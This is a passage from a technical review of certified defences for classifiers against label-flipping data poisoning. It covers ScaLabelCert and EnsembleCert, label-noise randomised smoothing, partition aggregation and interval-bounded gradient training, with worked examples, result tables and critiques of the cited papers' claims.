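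Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proved an earlier form of the result in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, which studies random label errors. They showed that a sufficiently regularised support vector machine gives the same solution as minimising a simpler loss without the hinge. In the notation used here, their condition is C ≤ 1/(nR²), where R² is the largest similarity of any input to itself. For the three examples this requires C ≤ 1/3, so the row-sum condition is less strict.

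### A weighted vote

Once all the coefficients equal C, the score of a test point t is

f(t) = C Σ yᵢQ(t, xᵢ)

The factor C changes the size of the score but not its sign. Each training example in effect votes for its own label, weighted by its similarity to the test point. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that this is a weighted nearest-neighbour model. Van Rooyen and colleagues identify it with the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an input with the average of each class.

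Every value of the regularisation parameter C below the threshold gives the same classifier, and the threshold depends only on the features, so C does not need to be tuned on the suspect labels.

Multiplying each vote yᵢQ(t, xᵢ) by the sign of the original score gives contributions a₁, …, aₙ with sum S, where positive contributions support the prediction. Flipping label i turns aᵢ into −aᵢ and lowers the sum by 2aᵢ, so the prediction changes when the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. As in least squares, flipping the largest contributions first gives the true radius.

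Suppose the contributions are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which sum to 1.0:

| Labels flipped | Sum of contributions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | tie |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | −0.6 | changed |

The smallest harmful change is two flips, so the radius is 1. This radius treats a tie as no change, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues do. LabelCert treats a tie, a score of zero, as a change and would give a radius of 0. Exact ties should be rare with real data, but anyone comparing the two methods should use the same rule for both.

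Sorting n contributions takes time proportional to n log n. The result is a sample-wise certificate, not a collective one.

### Kernel regression

A very wide network trained on squared error with a penalty behaves like kernel regression. Let Q be the matrix of similarities between training examples and q the list of similarities between the test point and each training example. The score is Σ yᵢwᵢ, with weights

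w = (Q + λI)⁻¹q

Since w doesn't depend on the labels, the same sorting procedure gives the exact radius, with yᵢwᵢ in place of yᵢQ(t, xᵢ). The procedure works for kernel regression at every positive λ, whereas the support vector machine has to be strongly regularised.

The three-example case shows what the inverse does. All the labels are 1 and q = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

| λ | Weights | Score | Score after flipping the third label |
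|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, −0.07, 0.53 | 0.77 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.04, 0.24 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.027, 0.016, 0.045 | 0.088 | −0.001 |

Examples 2 and 3 resemble each other, so their evidence overlaps. With little regularisation, the inverse corrects for this by giving nearly all of their shared weight to example 3, which makes the prediction depend heavily on one label. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the weights become proportional to q, so kernel regression approaches the same weighted vote as the support vector machine with a small C. Flipping one label still changes the predicted class in every row, but at λ = 10 it does so by a narrow margin.

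### More than two classes

With several classes, ScaLabelCert trains one model per class, as LabelCert does. When C is small, comparing the models' scores amounts to comparing the test point's total similarity to the training examples in each class. Changing an example's label moves its contribution from one class's total to another's.

The adversary succeeds if the label changes make the network predict any other class. Checking this directly is awkward because the new class must beat every other class at once. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that it is enough to find the fewest label changes each other class needs to overtake the currently predicted class, and then take the smallest of these numbers.

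Once some class overtakes the current winner, the winner is no longer on top, so the prediction has changed, perhaps to a third class. The fewest label changes that let some class overtake the winner are therefore enough to change the prediction, and the easier question can't give a smaller number than the original one. It can't give a larger number either, because any new winner must have overtaken the old one.

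A small example has six training images:

| Class | Similarities to the test image | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Truck | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Frog | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |

Relabelling the first cat as a frog gives cat 0.5 and frog 0.8, so frog overtakes cat. Truck now has the highest total, so the prediction is truck, not frog. The certificate depends only on whether the prediction changes, which it does here after one relabelling.

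The easier question can be answered by sorting. Moving an example with positive similarity q to the challenger closes the gap between the current winner and the challenger by 2q if the example was in the winning class, and by q if it was in a third class. An example with negative similarity lowers the total of its own class, so the adversary moves it to the current winner instead. The algorithm sorts these reductions and adds them up, starting with the largest, until they exceed the gap. Repeating this for each challenger takes time proportional to Kn log n for K classes.

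### Making a particular class win

Finding how many changes one named class needs to win is harder. In the example, frog needs two, one from cat and one from truck. A single model's certificate doesn't require this number, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues use it when they combine many models into an ensemble.

The smallest number of label changes that makes a named class win lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the fewest changes the named class needs to overtake the original winner, found by sorting. For the upper bound, an algorithm repeatedly relabels the example that most reduces the named class's gap to the current leader, updating the leader after each change. The number of changes made by the time the named class wins is the upper bound. The algorithm takes time proportional to n² in the worst case. In the ensemble experiments, certificates computed from the two bounds were mostly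 the same.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the exact problem NP-hard but give no proof. They write it as an integer program with nK binary variables and note that exhaustive search takes exponential time. This doesn't show that the problem is NP-hard, because they also write the overtaking problem as an integer program and then solve it by sorting.

When no similarity is negative, the claim is wrong unless P = NP. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) studies an election in which votes have different weights and someone can change up to k of them to make a chosen candidate win. This is the same problem if training examples are the voters and classes are the candidates, and the paper solves it in polynomial time. The algorithm fixes a score r that no rival may exceed. For each rival above r, it relabels that rival's heaviest examples until the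 score is low enough. If the chosen class is still below r, it then relabels the heaviest examples that remain. It needs to try only a limited number of values of r. ScaLabelCert could therefore compute the exact number for non-negative kernels instead of bounding it from above and below.

With negative similarities, the problem is NP-hard even for three classes. Suppose the named class has examples with similarities −s₁, …, −sₙ, where the numbers sᵢ add up to 2S. Its two rivals each have a total of S, made up of many examples whose similarities are smaller than any sᵢ. With n changes, the named class can tie with its rivals only if the adversary moves all n of its negative examples to them, which raises its total to zero. Each rival must then lose exactly S, so the adversary must divide the numbers sᵢ into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether this is possible is the Partition problem,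 which is NP-complete. Faliszewski and colleagues show that it stays NP-complete when none of the numbers is very small compared with their total, which keeps the number of small examples manageable.

### Results on images

Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained an infinitely wide network to predict labels from image features instead of raw pixels. They took these features from two networks that Levine and Feizi (2020) had trained without labels for *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The CIFAR-10 features came from SimCLR, which learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. The features for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, came from RotNet, which learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

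Because the features don't depend on the labels, the certificate covers the whole classifier. It doesn't cover attacks that also tamper with the images used to train SimCLR or RotNet. The approach also needs a good feature extractor, which a company with unusual data may not have.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report "non-trivial" certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, using a single strongly regularised model. Levine and Feizi's earlier ensembles had no certified predictions beyond 500 flips. On MNIST 1/7, the two-digit dataset that Meyer and colleagues also used, a single kernel-regression model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips that reduced the best ensemble of such models to zero.

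These are the first exact certificates for neural networks against label poisoning on common image benchmarks, but the CIFAR-10 network has only one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so its output is a linear function of the SimCLR features. Its neural tangent kernel is essentially the inner product of two feature vectors. With a small C, the model adds up the features of each class's training images and measures how well the test image matches each total. SimCLR handles the harder task of extracting useful features, which the adversary can't change.

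The linear kernel also avoids a limit that Mohgaonkar and colleagues report. They ran kernel regression as a single model only on MNIST 1/7, because it needs the similarity between every pair of training examples, which means 2.5 billion numbers for CIFAR-10. With a linear kernel, kernel regression is the same as ridge regression on the features, so the exact method of Meyer and colleagues needs to invert only a matrix with one row per feature. A larger dataset doesn't make that inversion harder.

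Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared ScaLabelCert with a method that bounds the parameters throughout gradient descent. ScaLabelCert certified far more CIFAR-10 predictions. They attribute the difference to the other method's loose bounds, but the models also differed. The other method certified a linear layer trained for two epochs (passes through the data), whereas ScaLabelCert certified an infinitely wide network trained to completion with strong regularisation. Some of the gap may therefore come from a more robust model rather than a tighter proof.

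The reported run times for ensembles average from 5 seconds to just under 2 minutes per CIFAR-10 test image, and from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes per MNIST image, depending on the number of models. A single model should be much faster. Sorting 50,000 contributions for each of nine challengers takes about 7 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second once it has the similarities.

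### Was the problem made easy by choosing an easy model?

ScaLabelCert is faster than LabelCert because it restricts C to a range in which the problem is easy. A user who wants a larger C still needs the integer program. Mohgaonkar and colleagues argue that a small C is a sensible choice anyway, because it limits the influence of each training example, which makes the model more robust to wrong labels. They accept that it may not give the best accuracy on clean data.

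To measure the loss of accuracy, they trained models on CIFAR-10 with a range of values of C, using training sets of several sizes and five random samples for each size. Accuracy was constant below the threshold, as the theorem implies, and they describe it as competitive with the accuracy at larger values of C. They plot these results but don't give a figure for the difference.

They didn't run this test on MNIST because, they say, the threshold there is much higher, at around C = 100. But a high threshold doesn't rule out that the restriction lowers accuracy on MNIST. Dividing every similarity by 1,000 and multiplying C by 1,000 leaves the classifier unchanged, so a high threshold may only mean that the similarities are small numbers. Measuring the restriction's effect requires comparing accuracy at the threshold with accuracy above it.

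Van Rooyen and colleagues provide some independent evidence on the weighted vote's robustness and accuracy. If each label flips at random with probability ρ below one half, the vote's expected score shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ but keeps its sign. On an artificial dataset designed to defeat ordinary convex losses, with 40% of the labels flipped, the vote made no errors, while a hinge-loss classifier with almost no regularisation had an error rate of 42%. On one of their real datasets, though, the vote's error rate was 19% with clean labels, 10% label noise and 20% label noise, while the hinge loss had error rates of 5%, 15% and 21%. Strong regularisation can therefore reduce accuracy substantially when most of the labels are right.

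Those experiments used random errors, not worst-case ones. The kernel-regression results of Mohgaonkar and colleagues are more relevant because the certificate is available at any λ. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the models in their ensembles were so fragile that exact information about them barely improved the ensemble's certificate, but with λ = 10 it improved the certificate substantially. This supports their claim that regularisation makes a model more robust in the worst case as well. LabelCert can't handle 50,000 labels, so nobody can yet make the same comparison exactly for support vector machines on CIFAR-10. It could be made on the small graph datasets by running LabelCert with values of C on both sides of the threshold and comparing certified accuracy.

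## Certificates from random label noise and from voting

ScaLabelCert is fast because strong regularisation produces a model that is easy to certify. Two older defences also change the classifier to make the proof easier, but by combining many models. One trains each model on randomly altered labels, and the other trains each model on a different part of the data. In both cases the basic proof is a black-box certificate, which uses only the models' votes and not how the models learn. It therefore applies to almost any learning algorithm, but it can greatly underestimate how robust the classifier is. A white-box certificate also uses knowledge of how the models are trained.

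### Training on randomly flipped labels

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against altered inputs, classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) moved the noise to the training labels. For each test point, its smoothed classifier predicts the class that a model would be more likely to give if it were trained after flipping each binary label independently with probability q, where q is below one half. An adversary who changes a few labels barely changes the distribution of the noisy label vectors, so a class that was much more likely than the other will still be predicted.

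The proof measures the difference between two probability distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Compare the noisy labels that come from the altered training set with those that come from the original. Each altered label contributes

(1−q) ln((1−q)/q) + q ln(q/(1−q)) = (1−2q) ln((1−q)/q)

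to the divergence, and unaltered labels contribute nothing. The noise is independent across labels, so r altered labels contribute r times this amount.

Now let p be the probability of the losing class under the original labels. The prediction can change only if the altered labels raise that probability to one half. The divergence between an even split and a split of p to 1−p is

½ ln(1/(2p)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1−p))) = −½ ln(4p(1−p)).

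Training a model and recording its prediction can't increase the divergence, so the noisy label vectors must differ by at least this much before the prediction can change. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1−p)) / (2(1−2q) ln((1−q)/q)).

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.01, the numerator is 3.229 and the denominator is 0.162. The ratio is 19.9, so the certified radius is 19 flips. With q = 0.1 and the same p, the ratio falls to 0.92, so the certified radius is 0. More noise makes each flip matter less, but it also makes the models less accurate and usually raises p, so the best q depends on the data.

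The formula is simple but not tight. Given only p and q, we can work out the worst possible learning algorithm, which predicts the losing class on exactly those noisy label vectors that the adversary's changes make much more likely. This calculation raises the radius in the example from 19 to 33. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that the tight bound certifies about twice as many flips as the formula, although preparing to compute it can take a lot of computation.

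### Replacing samples with a formula

One way to estimate p is to draw many noisy label vectors and retrain the model on each. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) puts the number of samples needed in the thousands, which is too many retrainings for most models. The estimate would also have a small chance of being wrong, so the certificate would hold only with high probability.

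Least squares and ridge regression avoid both problems because their score is a weighted sum of the labels, z·y. Under random flips the score becomes a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality bounds the chance that such a sum falls far below its average. Suppose the predicted class is 1, which requires a score of at least ½. For any t > 0 the quantity exp(t(½ − score)) is at least 1 whenever the score is ½ or lower, so its average is at least the probability of that event. Because the labels are independent, the average splits into a product:

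P(score ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) · Π E[exp(−t zᵢỹᵢ)]

Each factor is the average of two numbers, one for each value of the noisy label ỹᵢ. A one-dimensional search finds the t that gives the lowest bound, and this bound replaces p in the formula for the radius. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of training labels and involves no random sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty.

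The step also works for probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. On one dataset, the best noise level was q = 0.0001, where certifying 23 flips requires p to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴.

The proof doesn't cover the procedure as published. It treats the weights z as fixed, but they depend on the ridge penalty λ, which Rosenfeld and colleagues set from an estimate of the noise in the training labels. An adversary who changes the labels therefore also changes λ and the weights. Choosing λ without using the labels would close this gap.

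### What label smoothing achieved

Rosenfeld and colleagues presented the method as the first to certify individual predictions against any kind of data poisoning. They tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, IMDB film reviews, and Dogfish, a set of ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at one noise level for each dataset.

| Dataset | Training labels | q | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips |
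|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 51.7 |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 53.9 |

On Dogfish, an attack with at most 23 flips per test image defeated an undefended network on more than 99% of the images, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were classified correctly and certified up to 175 flips. (The paper's text gives q = 0.12 for this result, but its table fits 0.012.)

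These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the sorting method that Meyer and colleagues published two years later gives better answers for the same kind of model. The difference is clearest on Dogfish. With 1,800 labels and q = 0.0001, the noise leaves every label unchanged about 84% of the time, so the smoothed classifier always predicts the same class as plain ridge regression, whatever the training labels are. If changing that prediction takes m flips, sorting certifies m − 1. The noise makes those m flips with probability of about qᵐ, so p can't be lower than that, and the smoothing formula gives a radius of at most about m/2.

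At higher noise levels the smoothed classifier does differ from the plain one, but sorting still helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels with the largest effect on the score. On MNIST 1/7, the accuracy that survived this attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy. They did not call the result a guarantee because they had not ruled out an attack that loosens the Chernoff bound more. No such attack exists, because for any fixed t, flipping a label multiplies the bound by a factor that grows with the size of the label's weight, so flipping the r most influential labels always loosens it the most. Flipping those labels and recomputing the bound would therefore give a white-box certificate for the smoothed classifier's prediction whenever the result is still below one half.

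### Voting over separate parts of the data

In partition aggregation, Levine and Feizi split the training data into k parts, train one model on the labels in each part and let the models vote. Each changed label affects only the model whose part contains it, so it can change at most one vote.

The split must ignore the labels, or flipping a label could move an example from one part to another and affect two models. Levine and Feizi sort the images by their pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn, which also makes the parts nearly equal in size. Training must be deterministic too, so they fix the order of the examples and the random seeds.

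Turning one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certified radius is

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

after subtracting 1 from the gap if ties go to the runner-up. The radius can't exceed k/2, however robust the models are, because there are only k votes.

A larger k raises this ceiling but leaves each model with fewer labels. Levine and Feizi partly compensate by letting all the models share features that a network learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. In the table below, the median radius is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

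| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8 | 95.6 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7 | 93.9 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.6 | 95.8 | 176 |

The vote is much more accurate than a single model. Its median radii are more than double those of label smoothing on CIFAR-10 and more than triple on MNIST. With 50 parts, the median radius already equals the maximum of 25, so the number of voters, rather than the quality of the models, limits the certificate.

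The certified radius depends heavily on the shared features. If the adversary may also insert or delete images, the models can no longer safely use features learned from the whole dataset, and the best median radius on CIFAR-10 drops to 9 insertions or deletions.

Drawing the subsets at random, as in bagging, would gain little. Levine and Feizi calculate that with 60,000 examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, up to 16.7% of the models train on a flipped label if the subsets are disjoint, compared with 15.4% if they are random. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that bagging's guarantees are only probabilistic.

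Overlapping subsets can help if their structure is fixed in advance. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into smaller pieces, uses d times as many models, and gives each piece to d of them. One altered example can now affect d votes, but some of those models may not have voted for the winner, so the adversary gains less from changing their votes. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against inserted or removed examples by up to 3.87 percentage points. The argument also covers label flips if the split ignores the labels. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) is another defence that votes over parts of the data, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues class it, like the others, as black-box.

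### Tight for the votes, exact for the classifier

The vote bound assumes that a single label flip can change the vote of any part's model to any class. The bound is tight if only the votes are known, because some set of models with those votes is that fragile. But it need not be exact for the classifier in use, where it may take dozens of flips to change each model's vote.

The two coincide in an extreme experiment by Levine and Feizi on MNIST 1/7. They used 13,007 parts, each containing one label, and grouped the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each model predicts its one training label for images in the same cluster as its training image and the opposite label for the others. Flipping that label always changes the model's vote, so the assumption is true and the vote bound is exact. Every correctly classified test image, 95.5% of the total, is certified up to 5,952 flips, or 45.8%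 of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified about 60% of the test images at 2,000 flips. The clusters already separate the two digits almost perfectly, so the labels are needed only to identify which cluster contains the ones, and very many of them would have to be wrong to change the result.

Most parts contain more than one label. On CIFAR-10 with 10 parts, each model learns from 5,000 labels, so it is very pessimistic to assume that flipping one of them can change the model's vote.

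### Counting the flips each part needs

EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues introduced together with ScaLabelCert, replaces the assumption with the minimum number of label flips in each model's part of the training data that would make the model predict a given class. ScaLabelCert supplies these numbers for wide networks. EnsembleCert then looks for the smallest total number of flips that changes the vote.

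Suppose five parts vote 4 to 1 between two classes. The gap is 3, so the vote bound certifies 1 flip. Now suppose that changing the votes of the four majority models takes 3, 4, 6 and 7 flips respectively. The adversary has to change two votes, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 flips, so the true radius is 6.

With two classes, the adversary can minimize label flips by switching the models that need the fewest flips first. This can fail with more classes, because some switches narrow the gap more than others. Suppose the adversary wants truck to overtake cat. Switching a model from cat to truck narrows the gap by two votes, while switching one from frog to truck, or from cat to frog, narrows it by one. Suppose one cat model would switch to truck after 9 flips, two frog models would switch to truck after 4 flips each, and all other switches take far more. To close a gap of two votes, the adversary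 should switch both frog models, which takes 8 flips. To close a gap of three, the adversary should switch the cat model and one frog model, which takes 13. Switching the models that need the fewest flips first would take 17.

Finding the fewest flips that close the vote gap is a knapsack problem with at most one change allowed per model. Such problems are hard in general, but here each change closes the gap by only one or two votes, and the gap can't exceed about the number of parts. EnsembleCert adds the parts one at a time and keeps a table of the fewest flips that close a gap of one vote, two votes and so on. It does this for every challenger, which takes time proportional to KN² for K classes and N parts. As with a single model, the challenger only has to overtake the current winner.

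If the numbers for the parts are exact, so is the certificate, because the parts share no labels and the label changes needed in each part add up. If some numbers are only lower bounds, as ScaLabelCert's can be with several classes, the certificate is still sound.

### Does splitting make a classifier more robust?

Mohgaonkar and colleagues used EnsembleCert to test how the number of parts affects robustness. For kernel regression with strong regularisation, fewer parts were better:

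| Dataset | Few parts | Median radius | Many parts | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, λ = 100 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST, λ = 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

The vote bound could never certify more than 5 flips with 10 parts or 6 flips with 12, so it missed nearly all of the robustness in the left half of the table. The advantage over the vote bound disappears with many parts, because each model is trained on so few labels that one flip often changes its prediction.

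Weak regularisation reverses the trend. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median radius grew almost in proportion to the number of parts, and the trend changed direction somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. For support vector machines with a small C, the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR-10 until the white-box and vote bounds met.

A rough calculation accounts for all three patterns. Suppose that a single model trained on all the data needs R flips, and that a model trained on one of N equal parts needs R/N because it has 1/N of the labels. If all the parts agree, the adversary must turn about half of them, at a total cost of

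N/2 × R/N = R/2.

The number of parts cancels out, and the ensemble is about half as robust as the single model. But if the models are so fragile that a few flips change each one's prediction regardless of how many labels it has, the total number of flips needed grows in proportion to the number of parts, N, and splitting helps. Very small parts reduce robustness further, because models with few labels disagree more often and the vote is closer even before any labels are flipped. This probably explains much of the fall on MNIST, where 1,200 parts leave only 50 labels each.

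The calculation also fits the comparisons between single models and ensembles. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found in their experiments that a single model had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind. They conclude that strong guarantees don't require very large ensembles, and ask whether splitting may even reduce a model's robustness.

The evidence supports them for strongly regularised kernel models, but the largest median radii on these two datasets come from Levine and Feizi's vote bound with many parts (392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST). Both sets of experiments used the same pretrained feature extractors but different models on top. With 1,200 parts on MNIST, Levine and Feizi certify a median of 485 flips, against 82 for kernel regression. Levine and Feizi's median is stricter, since it counts misclassified images as failures, while Mohgaonkar and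 colleagues take the median over correctly classified images only. So the choice of model can matter more than the number of parts or the tightness of the proof.

On CIFAR-10, a single strongly regularised model withstands more than 500 label flips, the most that Levine and Feizi's ensembles can certify. That limit comes from using 1,000 votes, so it doesn't show that the ensembles fail beyond 500 flips.

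A theoretical argument also supports splitting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the amount of poisoning any defence can tolerate has a limit, which depends on how few clean examples a learner needs. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of that limit. Single models can still do better in practice, because the loss of one half in the rough calculation is a constant factor.

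### Why the vote bound is still useful

EnsembleCert requires the number of flips each model can withstand, which is hard to establish for ordinary networks of finite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried it with a linear layer trained by gradient descent on fixed features, using intervals for the trained parameters to bound the flips for each part. This certified many more CIFAR-10 predictions than the vote bound, but it took so much computation that they tested only a few parts. They also used smoothed linear classifiers as the voters, bounding the flips for each part with the smoothing formula, and again found a clear gain when there were few parts.

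The vote bound requires only that training be deterministic and that each label be used to train only one model. The models can be deep networks with any architecture, loss or optimiser. Levine and Feizi report that training 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 takes about 20 seconds per model, or 5.5 hours in total on one graphics processor, and the work could be split across several machines. This excludes the time to learn the shared features, and it is short partly because each model is only a linear classifier on top of them. Certifying a prediction then only requires counting votes, whereas EnsembleCert takes seconds to minutes per image.

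EnsembleCert can also combine the two approaches, because changing any model's vote takes at least one label flip. It can count one flip for each part that is too hard to analyse and use a larger proven number for the rest. The resulting radius is never smaller than the one from the vote bound.

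## Bounding every model that gradient descent could reach

The vote bound covers any neural network because it doesn't depend on how the network learns. LabelCert, which replaces training with the conditions that a finished model must satisfy, is exact only for networks of infinite width. Most networks in use have finite width and don't belong to an ensemble. They are trained by gradient descent from particular starting weights, with the examples in a particular order, for a certain number of steps. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) follows those steps one at a time and computes a range for each weight that contains every value it could take under the label vectors in the perturbation set. The method, Abstract Gradient Training, is sound but approximate, and it can certify an ordinary training run against label flips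 without changing it.

### One interval per weight

Gradient descent usually works through the data in batches of b examples. For each batch it averages the examples' gradients (the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights), multiplies the average by a step size α and subtracts the result from the weights. The interval version starts with intervals of zero width at the starting weights and repeats four operations for each batch:

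1. Bound each example's gradient over all the weights in the current intervals, using the given label. For one weight, call the bounds gᵢ⁻ and gᵢ⁺.
2. Bound it again, allowing any label that the adversary could choose. Call these bounds hᵢ⁻ and hᵢ⁺.
3. Bound the average gradient by assuming that the k most damaging labels in the batch are wrong:

G⁺ = (1/b) · [ Σ gᵢ⁺ + the sum of the k largest (hᵢ⁺ − gᵢ⁺) ]
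G⁻ = (1/b) · [ Σ gᵢ⁻ + the sum of the k smallest (hᵢ⁻ − gᵢ⁻) ]

4. Move the ends of the weight's interval:

new w⁻ = w⁻ − αG⁺
new w⁺ = w⁺ − αG⁻

The first two operations account for wrong labels in earlier batches, because those labels affect how wide the current intervals are. The third accounts for wrong labels in the current batch. If the intervals contain every possible set of weights before a step, they also contain every possible set after it, so the final intervals contain every model that training could produce. To certify a test point, the method bounds each class's score over the final intervals and checks that the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class.

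Finding the exact range of a gradient is NP-hard in general, so Sosnin and colleagues compute bounds on that range. They use interval arithmetic to propagate the weight intervals forward through the network's layers and then backward to the gradients. For the forward pass they also use an extension of CROWN, an algorithm that bounds each layer's output between linear functions of the input. CROWN tends to give tighter bounds for deep networks and interval arithmetic for small ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter bounds.

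The budget k applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. A dataset with k wrong labels can't have more than k in any batch, so the certificate covers it. But the intervals also allow k wrong labels in every batch, and a label can be wrong on one pass through the data and right on the next. As with the box around a linear model, the k worst labels may differ from one weight to another.

### Two steps by hand

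A model with one weight shows how the intervals widen. It predicts wx, and its loss on an example is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is x(wx − y). Two of the four training examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and the other two have x = −1 and y = −1. For each example, the gradient is w − 1 with the given label and w + 1 with the flipped label. Training starts at w = 0 and uses all four examples in each step, with α = 0.5. At most one label may be wrong.

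In the first step w is exactly 0, so each gradient is −1 with the given label and 1 with the flipped label. The average gradient is −1 if no label is wrong and (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.5 if one is. The new weight is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5, and training can reach both ends.

In the second step, w can be anywhere in [0.25, 0.5]. The gradient with the given label is then between −0.75 and −0.5, and the gradient with the flipped label is at most 1.5. This gives

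G⁺ = (4 × (−0.5) + 2)/4 = 0 and G⁻ = −0.75,

where the 2 is the difference between 1.5 and −0.5. The new interval runs from 0.25 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. But ordinary training gives 0.75 with the correct labels and 0.375 with one flip, so the interval is now too wide at both ends.

| Step | Lowest and highest weight training can reach | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
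| 2 | 0.375, 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.438, 0.875 | 0.063 to 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.469, 0.938 | −0.313 to 1.719 |

For a test point at x = 1, the model predicts the positive class if w is above zero. The method certifies this prediction after three steps but not after four, even though the true weight never comes near zero.

The whole excess comes from using w twice, since the update subtracts from w a gradient that also depends on w. The lower end of the new interval combines the lowest weight, 0.25, with a gradient that occurs only at the highest, 0.5. In real training, a higher weight has a higher gradient, so the update subtracts more from it, and the gap between any two weights halves at each step before the labels add to it. The interval calculation does not account for this dependence and multiplies the gap by 1.5 instead. In general the factors are 1 − αc and 1 + αc, where c is the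 curvature of the loss. After ten steps the interval in the example is 28 wide, while the true range is less than 0.5 wide.

A smaller step size delays the growth but also delays the learning, because reaching the same weight takes more steps. Consistent with this, Sosnin and colleagues found on a regression task that a higher learning rate sped up both the training and the deterioration of the bounds. Larger batches tightened the bounds, because the same number of altered examples made up a smaller share of each average. Deeper and wider networks had looser bounds.

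### When gradients need clipping

Clipping a gradient means cutting off any value above a limit κ or below −κ. Some adversaries can insert arbitrary examples, and an example with enormous features can have an enormous gradient, so without clipping no finite interval would contain all the possible weights. With clipping, k replaced examples can contribute at most kκ to the sum, and the upper bound becomes

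G⁺ = (1/b) · [ the sum of the b − k largest gᵢ⁺ + kκ ].

Label flips don't require gradient clipping. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the label is that class. Changing the label therefore changes the derivative by at most 1, and the gradient stays finite. Anyone who clips anyway also has to clip in the real training run, because the certificate covers only the training procedure it describes.

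According to the paper's text, a larger κ raised certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy on one medical dataset. The formula implies the reverse, because a larger κ gives every inserted example more influence. The text therefore probably has the direction backwards.

Cross-entropy causes a different problem when there are many classes, because interval arithmetic treats the class probabilities separately and ignores the fact that they add up to 1. If there are ten classes and each score is known only to lie between −1 and 1, the probability of any one class can be as high as 0.45. Interval arithmetic allows all ten probabilities to be 0.45 at once, for a total of 4.5. With two classes, the corresponding total is only 1.76. Sosnin and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker for multi-class problems than for regression or binary classification.

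### Experiments with label flips

For a network with a hidden layer of 128 units, trained on an artificial two-class dataset, five label flips widened the bounds about as much as small changes to the features of 200 examples. A flip moves a label from 0 to 1, whereas the feature changes were limited to a small distance. In regression, where labels can change by small amounts, label errors widen the bounds less than feature errors of the same size, because features affect both the forward and backward passes, while labels affect only the backward pass.

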